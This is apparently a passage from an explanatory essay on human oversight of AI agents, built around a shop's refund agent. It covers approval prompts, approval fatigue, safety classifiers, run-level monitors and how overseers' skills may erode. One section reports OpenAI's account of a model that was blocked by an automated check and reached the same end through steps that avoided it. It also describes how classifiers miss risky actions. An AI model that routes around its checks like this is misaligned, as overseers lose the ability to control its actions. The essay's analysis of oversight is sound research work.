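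Rules can also depend on how easily someone can undo an action. Claude Code's newer "auto mode", described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, since a developer can review and reverse those edits afterwards. The shop could similarly hold each refund in a queue until the evening and let the clerk cancel it before then. This would be level 6 on Sheridan's scale, where a person has a limited time to veto an action.

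These rules fail for general-purpose tools. A shell tool accepts any command as text, so the same tool can list the files in a folder or delete them. Likewise, if the shop's agent worked through a payment company's website, one click would open an order and another would refund it, and a rule for the browser tool would cover both. The shop would have to either interrupt the clerk to approve every browser action or let the agent make payments unchecked.

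Developers have tried narrower rules based on the text of a command, such as approving in advance anything that starts with "python". But a Python program can do almost anything the shell can. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python that were almost as broad. Auto mode ignores these rules while it is on, although Anthropic acknowledges that its list of rules to ignore will always be incomplete.

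The shop's best protection is to give the agent a tool that can only refund a charge, with no shell or browser access to the payment system. Anthropic trains Claude on its own shell, file-editing and browser tools, and says the model uses them more reliably than custom equivalents. That is a reason to use standard tools where they exist, but there is no standard refund tool, so the shop loses little by writing its own.

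### Batches, scripts and the provider's servers

So far the agent has made one call at a time to a tool that the shop runs. Anthropic's current documentation describes three arrangements in which the pause gives a person less chance to step in.

In the first, one response contains several tool calls. The harness receives them all before running any, so it can run one and hold another. But the model chose them all without seeing any results. If the agent emitted the order lookup and the refund together, it would have chosen the refund before reading the record, and the two order numbers would arrive too late to affect that choice. Developers can turn off parallel calls.

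The model can also write a script that makes many calls. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking whether 20 employees have kept to their budgets. One script looks up all 20 and returns only those who overspent, which avoids 20 rounds through the model. The script runs on Anthropic's servers, but when it calls one of the developer's tools, it pauses and the harness receives the call. The result goes back to the script, and the model receives only the script's final output.

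The shop's agent might use a script to work through a morning's complaints:

```
for each complaint:
    charges = look_up_charges(customer)
    if two charges are for the same amount:
        refund(the later charge)
```

The harness could still pause each refund and ask the clerk. But the script's "if" line selects which customers to refund, and the model wrote that line before any record had come back. The agent's mistake about two lamps would become a rule that refunds every customer who bought the same thing twice, and the model would never read the order numbers. If the clerk can read code, she could find the mistake in the script, which the harness receives with the first paused call.

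She would also have only about four minutes to respond before the script stops waiting and gets a timeout error, after which the model typically tries the call again. While a call is pending, the harness can return only tool results, so she could refuse the call by returning an error but could not send the model a separate message. Anthropic describes scripts as a weak fit for tools that need immediate user feedback between calls.

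By default, Claude calls a developer's tools directly, and scripts can use a tool only if the developer allows it. The shop could therefore let scripts look up orders but not issue refunds. It may have little reason to use scripts at all, though. On τ²-bench, where simulated customers each need only one or two calls at a time, Anthropic found that scripts left scores unchanged and cost about 8% more.

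In the third arrangement, the pause usually disappears. Anthropic runs some tools itself, including web search, web fetching and code execution. The model can search, read the results and search again on Anthropic's servers, and the developer's program normally receives the response only after this finishes. Anthropic lists two main exceptions. A response comes back incomplete if it reaches the limit on the number of rounds in the server's loop. If the model calls one of Anthropic's tools and one of the developer's in the same batch, Anthropic's tool waits until the developer returns the other tool's result.

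| Kind of call | Can the harness hold it? | What the clerk loses |
|---|---|---|
| One call to the shop's tool | Yes, indefinitely | Nothing |
| Several calls in one response | Yes, one by one | The model has not seen the other results |
| Calls from a script | Yes, for about four minutes | The model does not reason between calls |
| Tools on the provider's servers | Usually not | The chance to refuse |

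The shop would not lose much from this last arrangement, because these tools mostly gather information and the shop's payment tool runs on its own machines. But a web search could include a customer's name, and no one at the shop could stop the search.

### How people answer approval prompts

Many people turn off the approval prompts. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. The share was over 40% among experienced users, a level reached at about 750 sessions of use according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked, so turning off the prompts did not mean that they had stopped watching. Anthropic adds that some of the rise may be people adjusting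 the product to their preferences, since the default required approval for everything.

The same study looked at about a million tool calls that other companies' agents made through Anthropic's models. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. A Claude model made these classifications, and Anthropic could see only individual calls, not the rest of each company's system. The model classified only 0.8% of actions as irreversible, such as emailing a customer, which the shop's agent does at the end of every case.

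People who keep the prompts on approve nearly all of them. Anthropic reported an acceptance rate of 93% in its account of building auto mode, and its August 2026 figure was 97%. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove this, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were fine. In the same data, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which may mean that they review some things more closely.

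To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that the company was evaluating them, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

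These testers had no project of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than real developers. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing approval prompts with an automated check as Claude Code's default. But the decline over a session is harder to attribute to the test environment, because the environment did not change during the session.

The clerk's task is harder in one respect, because a mistaken refund looks like any other refund, while a dangerous shell command can look dangerous. If 10 in every 1,000 refunds were wrong and she caught them at the testers' overall rate, she would answer 1,000 prompts and stop one or two of the ten. At the rate the testers reached after 50 prompts, she might stop none.

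Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain why reviewing an agent's actions is so hard. The person has to pursue her own goal while acting as a safety inspector, and at each prompt she has to keep in mind the agent's plan, its earlier actions and the possible consequences. She also sees the agent's answer before forming her own, which makes her more likely to agree with it. They argue that repeated approval wears down the skills a reviewer needs, and they recommend deliberate friction in the interface, training in recognising fatigue, and rotating people through the role. At the shop, the interface could add friction by asking the clerk to pick the matching order before showing the agent's choice.

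Their position paper does not test these remedies, and some practitioners are moving in the other direction. Macedo's *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) classified 50 published recipes for running coding agents without step-by-step prompting, and only one relied mainly on a person to check the work.

### Taking part in the plan and in its execution

He and colleagues tested whether human involvement improves the results of an agent that writes a complete plan before it acts. They assigned 248 people to four groups, which differed in whether people could edit the plan and whether they could take part in its execution. In the groups that took part in execution, the agent proposed one action at each step. People could approve it, give written feedback and get another proposal, or choose the action and its inputs themselves. The last option gave them more control than an ordinary approval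 prompt, which only lets a person veto an action.

Each person worked through six simulated tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent's plans were flawed for the first three tasks in the table below and correct for the other three. The figures are the percentage of tasks that ended with a correct result.

| Task | Both automatic | Person in execution only | Person in planning only | Person in both |
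|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Credit card repayment | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| Booking a TV repair | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Setting alarms | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Booking flights | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| Planning a trip | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

Of the 124 people in the two groups that took part in execution, 114 changed at least one proposed action, and together they specified an action by hand 445 times. Yet the four groups' averages did not differ significantly, and taking part increased the mental effort people reported.

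The two tasks that the automatic agent nearly always failed help explain when a person at the pause is useful. In the trip task, the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request. People could see both the request and the choice, and those who took part in execution succeeded about four times as often, though still less than a quarter of the time. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but each step could produce only one action, so the agent left one transaction out. Nobody who took part only in execution fixed this. They could judge each proposed action, but no prompt appeared for the missing one. Similarly, a clerk who saw only the lamp agent's proposed calls would not see that it had failed to compare the order numbers.

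Taking part did not make people better judges of the outcome either. He and colleagues found that people trusted a correct result or distrusted a wrong one 64 to 66% of the time in all four groups. Plans that read well seem to have misled people. On the three tasks with flawed plans, between 3 and 27% of people in each group judged the plan correctly, so most trusted it.

The study used an old model, and participants could lose at most a bonus of a few pence per task, so a clerk with real money at stake might do better. Current agents also make fewer errors of this kind, so she would have to find fewer mistakes among more correct proposals.

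### Choosing which calls to refer to a person

If attention declines with each prompt, the shop should use prompts only where they are likely to help. A second model can check every call first. Claude Code's auto mode does this with a classifier that blocks actions it flags as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. A blocked agent usually tries another approach, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to prompting a person. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

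The classifier did somewhat worse on 52 risky actions that agents had actually attempted at Anthropic, missing 17% of them. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to.

The classifier would probably approve the lamp refund because Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's thoughts or tool results. Anthropic leaves those out so that a persuasive explanation or instructions planted in a web page can't sway the classifier, and it found that including them made the classifier worse at catching agents that had overstepped. At the shop, a classifier with the same input would receive an email asking for £40 back and a call that refunds £40, but not the order numbers, which are in a tool result.

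Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, trained a small model that does receive the results of earlier calls. For each proposed call it chooses between executing, asking a person and refusing. They object to rules by tool category because such rules treat writing to a scratch file and deleting someone's home folder alike, so people get needless prompts and learn to wave them through. Their model gives a probability to each option, written $p_E$, $p_A$ and $p_R$. If refusing is the most likely option, the harness refuses. Otherwise it calculates

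$$q_E = \frac{p_E}{p_E + p_A}$$

and runs the call only if $q_E$ reaches a threshold that the developer sets. With probabilities of 0.63 for executing, 0.27 for asking and 0.10 for refusing, $q_E$ is 0.7. A shop with a threshold of 0.5 would pay the refund, and a shop with a threshold of 0.8 would ask the clerk.

A guard of this kind can ask about calls that are fine to run, or run calls it should have asked about. Other models, without special training, tended to reduce one error by making far more of the other. DeepSeek-V3 asked about only 3.7% of the calls that were fine to run, but it ran more than 57% of those it should have asked about. Chen and colleagues report that their model kept both errors low, but only their model had been trained on examples labelled under the same scheme as the test, so the comparison partly measures familiarity with the labels. They also did not test whether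 their model would compare two order numbers before letting a refund through.

Even an accurate warning that a call may be wrong doesn't settle whether to ask a person. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, argue that the decision depends on how much asking would improve the result. If $h$ is the run so far and $Q$ is the expected value of an option, including its costs, the advantage of asking is

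$$Q_{\text{ask}}(h) - Q_{\text{continue}}(h)$$

A failure score covers only the second term. To measure both terms, they replayed runs of the household game ALFWorld to the same point and tried each option from there: continue, hand over to an expert program, or quit. When the failure score was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, so a high score was not enough to choose between them.

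They then trained two otherwise identical controllers, one to predict failure and the other to predict the value of handing over. The first fell short of the best available option by 0.51 and the second by 0.09, on a scale where quitting is worth zero. In a live test on 300 new tasks, a controller trained on the results of handing over did so in 35% of runs and succeeded in 45%, while one that reacted to the risk of failure handed over in 48% and succeeded in 37%. Both handed over to a stronger model, GPT-5.4, which, unlike a clerk, does not get tired of prompts. The benefit was small on two reasoning benchmarks.

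The same calculation applies to the refund desk, here with invented figures. Suppose a £40 refund has a 5% chance of being wrong, so paying it without a check costs the shop £2 on average. Asking the clerk takes a minute of her time, which costs 25p. If her prompt shows only the amount and the date, and she catches one wrong refund in ten, asking her saves 20p on average, which is less than her time costs. If the prompt shows both order numbers and she catches nine in ten, asking saves £1.80, even though the refund is no more likely to be wrong.

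## Supervising a whole episode

An approval prompt shows the clerk one call, but an agent on a long task may make dozens of calls for a single request. A clerk who cannot judge each call might still follow the run as a whole. If the agent gathered information, interpreted it, chose what to do and then did it, in that order, she could check its work before each new stage.

### The order of an agent's steps

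Researchers have looked for this kind of order mainly in coding agents, which leave detailed logs. The researchers label each step by type of activity and then study the sequence of labels.

In *Your Agent Has a Genome*, Deng (2026) labelled the steps in 347 runs of DunCrew, a ReAct-style system for everyday tasks such as programming, web searches and writing documents. "Explore" covers reading and searching. "Execute" covers writing files, running commands and anything that fits nowhere else. "Verify" covers reading back a file the agent has just written, testing after a change, and retrying a tool that failed. Software assigns these three labels by rule, but the model marks its own planning steps as "plan", because a tool call does not reveal whether the agent was planning. The table shows how often each kind of step came next.

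| Current step | Next: explore | Next: execute | Next: plan | Next: verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 57.2% | 23.0% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Execute | 20.1% | 68.0% | 9.8% | 2.1% |
| Plan | 56.8% | 20.7% | 0.0% | 22.5% |
| Verify | 39.1% | 19.5% | 40.2% | 1.1% |

DunCrew worked in bursts rather than passing once from exploring to planning to executing. After exploring it usually explored again, and after executing it usually executed again. After planning, it went back to exploring far more often than it went on to execute.

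The agent almost never verified straight after executing. The 2.1% understates how often it checked its work, though, because it counts only checks made in the very next step. If the agent edited a file, thought about it and then ran a test, that test would not count. The totals imply that around three-quarters of the 99 verify steps followed a plan step. Verifying was still rare, at 3.3% of all steps, yet 92.5% of the tasks succeeded. All 20 tasks in which a check came straight after an execute step succeeded, but at that overall rate, 20 successes in a row would happen by chance about one time in five.

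The figure does not hold for other agents either. Deng also labelled 2,000 public runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent. In the main comparison, a check followed an edit 54.2% of the time in runs that solved the problem and 28.1% of the time in runs that did not. Elsewhere in the paper, Deng contradicts this by reporting the two rates as 28.1% and 13.5%. Both pairs are far above 2.1%, partly because Deng counted submitting the finished work as verification for SWE-agent.

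An agent may not follow the sequence of steps its developers give it. *From Plan to Action*, a 2026 study of SWE-agent, compared runs with the plan the agent was told to follow, which was to navigate the code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. One run spent four steps on reproducing the bug before it had looked around the code. Another went straight from navigation to patching, then submitted its work untested. Anthropic writes in *How Claude Code works* that the phases of its own agent's loop, which are gathering context, taking action and verifying results, "blend together".

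If the model labeled both thoughts in the lamp case as planning, the run would be labeled plan, explore, plan, execute. Plan-explore-plan is the only three-step pattern that Deng linked to significantly lower success, at 83.3% of 42 tasks. But a correct refund to a customer whom the shop really had charged twice would produce the same labels.

Deng built a program called Governor that monitors the labels and adds a warning to the agent's context when a risky pattern appears. The success rate rose from 88.1% to 94.3% after Governor was introduced, though Deng compared two periods rather than assigning tasks at random. One of Governor's rules prompts the agent to check its work after three execute steps in a row. The shop's agent pays on its first execute step, so this rule would trigger too late to prevent a mistaken payment.

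### Phases and stages

Other studies use more labels than Deng does. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) uses 13, most of which are kinds of locating, patching and validating. In *CodeTracer* (2026), people label every step as checking the environment, installing software, inspecting or debugging, patching, or verifying. The table compares these labels with the four stages.

| Stage | Deng | *Beyond Resolution Rates* | *CodeTracer* |
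|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Explore | Locate | Inspect or debug |
| Information analysis | Partly plan | No label | No label |
| Decision and action selection | Plan | No label | No label |
| Action implementation | Execute | Patch | Install, patch |
| No matching stage | Verify | Validate | Check environment, verify |

Acquisition and implementation are easy to recognise over a whole episode because they leave traces in the tool calls. Analysis and decision are mostly invisible. *Beyond Resolution Rates* classes thinking as "general / other", along with changing directory. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) has a planning phase, but it leaves out reasoning-only steps when it reports the effects of an agent's work, since those steps change no files.

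Verification is a new round of acquisition and analysis after an action, not a separate stage in the model of Parasuraman and colleagues. This fits their remark that the stages can also form repeating cycles.

The labels also depend on context. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) points out that an agent may create a file to reproduce a bug, to fix it or to test the fix, so the same command can belong to any of three phases. A person watching live would have to know the agent's aim to tell which phase it was in.

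This matters when someone wants to know where a run went wrong. *CodeTracer* attributes a failure to the earliest stage with critical errors. The lamp agent wrote its false conclusion and called the refund tool in a single step. A reviewer who could give that step only one label would probably label it as acting, and the error would then seem to be in the refund rather than in the analysis.

*Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (2026) draws the boundaries by what the agent believes instead of what it does. A phase opens when the agent adopts a hypothesis, a conjecture that evidence can support or refute, and closes when it adopts the next one or the run ends:

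$$\phi_k = (x_k, h_k, A_k, E_k, b_k)$$

Here $h_k$ is the hypothesis, $x_k$ is everything in the run before it, $A_k$ and $E_k$ are the actions and evidence that belong to it, and $b_k$ is the point where the phase closes. In the lamp case, "both charges belong to one order" counts as a hypothesis because checking the order record can show it to be false. A clerk reading a list of the agent's hypotheses would see the false claim, whereas a list of its actions would show her only a lookup and a refund. But the scheme is meant to divide runs into units for training, and the refund follows its hypothesis within seconds, so she would read the list too late to stop it unless the harness held the payment.

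### The request, the result and the interruption

Even if the phases run together, every episode has a start and an end. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a loop in which a person starts the work with a prompt and Claude decides when to stop, either because it judges that the task is complete or because it needs more context. The user then checks the result.

Before the run, a person can limit what the agent may do. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, call this steering. It includes restricting the files and services an agent can reach, capping its budget, and breaking a large task into smaller ones. In the shop, the customer writes the request and the clerk is not present when the run starts, so all the steering happens earlier, when someone writes the agent's instructions and chooses its tools.

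A person can add a boundary in the middle of an episode by interrupting it, but only if they are watching. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one episode in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

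It then declined somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that a doubling of the user base changed the mix of sessions and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. The earlier rise was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. People may also have grown more willing to let the agent run.

New users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted about 5% of episodes, while experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users also turn off approval prompts more often, so Anthropic interprets the difference as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. It also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input.

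People mostly interrupted Claude to steer it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which a Claude model sorted by cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a harmful action was not among the five most common reasons, although some of the corrections may have stopped one.

Claude also stopped on its own. In 35% of those stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. It also asked for clarification on those complex tasks more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. The lamp agent's false conclusion gave it no reason to stop and ask.

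A refund episode is over too quickly for a clerk to interrupt it.

### Which decisions people keep

A later Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It separated planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

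On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four episodes, and each prompt led to about 10 actions, occasionally more than 100. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

Anthropic's two kinds of decision both belong to a single stage, decision and action selection, but at different scales. Users choose the goal and the approach at the start of an episode and leave the choices inside it to the model, which lets them keep a say without reading every step.

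It also leaves consequential choices to the model. In the lamp case, the shop made the planning decision when it wrote instructions to refund duplicate charges. Deciding whether these two charges are duplicates, and which one to reverse, would probably count as execution.

Users who knew the subject best often delegated the most actions per prompt, with about 12 in sessions the classifier rated expert and five in novice sessions. Hard evidence of success, such as passing tests, appeared in 28 to 33% of sessions with users of intermediate skill or better and in 15% of novice sessions. Delegating many steps may therefore work well when the person can recognise a wrong result. However, Anthropic inferred both expertise and success from the transcripts and could not see whether anyone used the work.

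### Harm that no single step reveals

Some harms are visible only when a person looks at several actions together. The kettle refund is a small example. It broke the shop's rule only because a replacement had already been sent.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes more serious cases. During limited internal use, a model trained to work on its own for very long periods kept trying when it hit restrictions that had made earlier models stop and return to the user. In one incident, an automated check blocked the model, which then pursued the same end through steps that did not trigger the check. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

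OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole run so far rather than just the latest action. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who looks at the record and lets the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and trained this model to remember them better.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The result is encouraging but hard to weigh, because OpenAI published no counts and set the severity ratings itself, and the replayed runs did not always repeat the original behaviour. The design does solve one problem with approval prompts, since it asks for a person's attention when the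 record contains a reason for it instead of at every sensitive call.

The shop could catch some of these patterns with ordinary software. Suppose it requires approval for refunds above £50 and the agent refunds one customer £120 in three payments of £40. A rule that checks each refund separately would allow all three, while a running total for each customer would stop the second. But the shop has to think of the pattern in advance, whereas a model that reads the whole record might notice one nobody had listed.

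A monitor can only use what is in its record. If a warehouse worker had posted the replacement kettle without updating the order, no review of the refund episode could have found the conflict. Model providers face a similar limit. Anthropic, for example, cannot reliably link the calls of other companies' agents into sessions. The shop keeps the whole log, so it is better placed to review the episode.

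### Reconstructing what the agent did

After an episode, a person has the result and the record, but the result alone can mislead. Passi and Singh spent time with a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on its own routine tasks. In one task, an agent compared how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its figures fell within the accepted range, so someone checking only the output would have accepted them. The lead researcher found that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group, whereas the laboratory's method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. That fly happened to move at close to the group's mean speed.

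The shop could have the same problem for months. An agent that never compares order numbers will still be right about every customer whose card the shop charged twice by mistake. A manager who checked only whether those refunds were due would conclude that the agent worked. The flaw would show up only when a customer bought two lamps in separate orders and the agent mistook the second charge for a duplicate.

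Reading the record would reveal the missing comparison, but records are long. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which the clerk would need about half an hour to read at the pace assumed earlier.

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether other models could do this reading and pick out the decisions a person should check. In one of three tests, they took 100 real coding sessions in which the user had objected to something the agent did, and cut off each record just before the objection. A monitoring model had to identify the decision that needed checking and point to the evidence for it. In one example, the agent was about to delete saved data that the user wanted to keep.

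Eight models found at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 34 to 55% of cases. Averaged over three of the models, the rate fell from 66.7% on the shortest third of the records to 42.2% on the longest third, where a person would most need the monitors' help.

Sun and colleagues then reorganised the record before the monitor read it. Their method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, uses fixed rules rather than a model to sort a run into units that each contain a demand, the agent's action and the response. It groups the units by task and links each one to the original text. With the reorganised record, all eight models found the evidence more often, at 37 to 61%. Seven of the eight also described the decision in a way that came closer to what the user had objected to, but the best score was only about 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1.

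They also built the method into Codex and tried it on five research tasks adapted from known problems. In one, the agent's tests of a connection to an outside service had passed, but the record contained only a stored response and no live request. Codex mentioned this only when the review was used. Because the team chose tasks it knew had something to find, the five cases do not show how often the review would raise false alarms.

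For the lamp refund, a record in this form would show the customer's complaint next to the order lookup and its two order numbers, followed by the refund. The reader would still have to make the comparison the agent skipped, but would have the information for it in front of them.

### Whether overseeing wears out the overseer

All of these methods rely on a person to judge what she is shown. Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with agents erodes her ability to do so, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening, so she is least prepared on the rare occasions when she must step in. For example, a clerk who has only ever approved refunds may not think to check whether a customer has forgotten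 what he ordered, a common mistake she would have learned about by handling complaints herself.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, which they do not measure. Developers often train models on signs of human approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and those summaries will make the next review less careful.

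Much of their evidence on fading skills comes from other kinds of automation, from people using chatbots, and from programmers' own accounts. It makes the worry reasonable but does not show how quickly people who supervise agents lose skill. Anthropic's interruption figures suggest the opposite, at least for programmers, who step in more often with experience. But those figures do not show whether the extra interruptions caught more mistakes.

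One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as its plan unfolds. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The distinction between search engines and agents is convincing, but how fast people adjust is an empirical question, and the evidence is still thin.

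Another objection is that better tools and clearer explanations will solve the problem. They partly agree, and several of their own proposals are tools. But an explanation works only if the reader still has the skill and patience to question it, and a wrong explanation can increase her trust. An interface also cannot fix a shift that is too long or make up for a reviewer who does not know the subject. This is probably their strongest reply, because the shop could improve its prompt in an afternoon and still leave one person to answer a thousand prompts.

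The last objection is that well-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such models, and that a system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail. Training on people's preferences can't fix this by itself if the raters have stopped looking closely. The lamp case supports them, since the agent had no goal the shop would object to and still paid out £40 by mistake.

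Some of their remedies suit a refund desk. The clerk could decide a few cases each day without the agent, to keep in practice. The shop could plant known errors among the refunds and give her a break or more training when she misses one. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring workers this way is also surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes. They also recommend batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and a person then examines the related actions together.

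### What a review can still undo

In the shop's case, the value of a review after the episode depends on what has already left the building.

| What the agent did | What the shop can still do |
|---|---|
| Looked up the orders | Nothing to undo |
| Put the £40 in a queue until the evening | Cancel it |
| Sent the £40 to the customer's card | Ask her to pay it back |
| Told her about the refund | Send a correction |
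| Followed instructions that allowed the mistake | Change them before the next customer writes |

Once the £40 has reached her card, recovering it usually depends on her cooperation. A shop may decide that her goodwill or the clerk's time is worth more than the money. In the kettle case, the customer has both the $80 and the new kettle, and the shop could ask for either one back.

A late review is more useful for future refunds. Once the clerk has found the lamp mistake, ordinary software can check every past duplicate-charge refund and list those where the two order numbers differ. The shop would learn whether it had lost £40 or several thousand pounds, and could require the comparison from then on.

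If the shop queued its refunds, the clerk could review the whole day's list at once and cancel the lamp refund before it went out. The agent's message to the customer would have to wait too, or the clerk would be cancelling a refund the shop had already promised.
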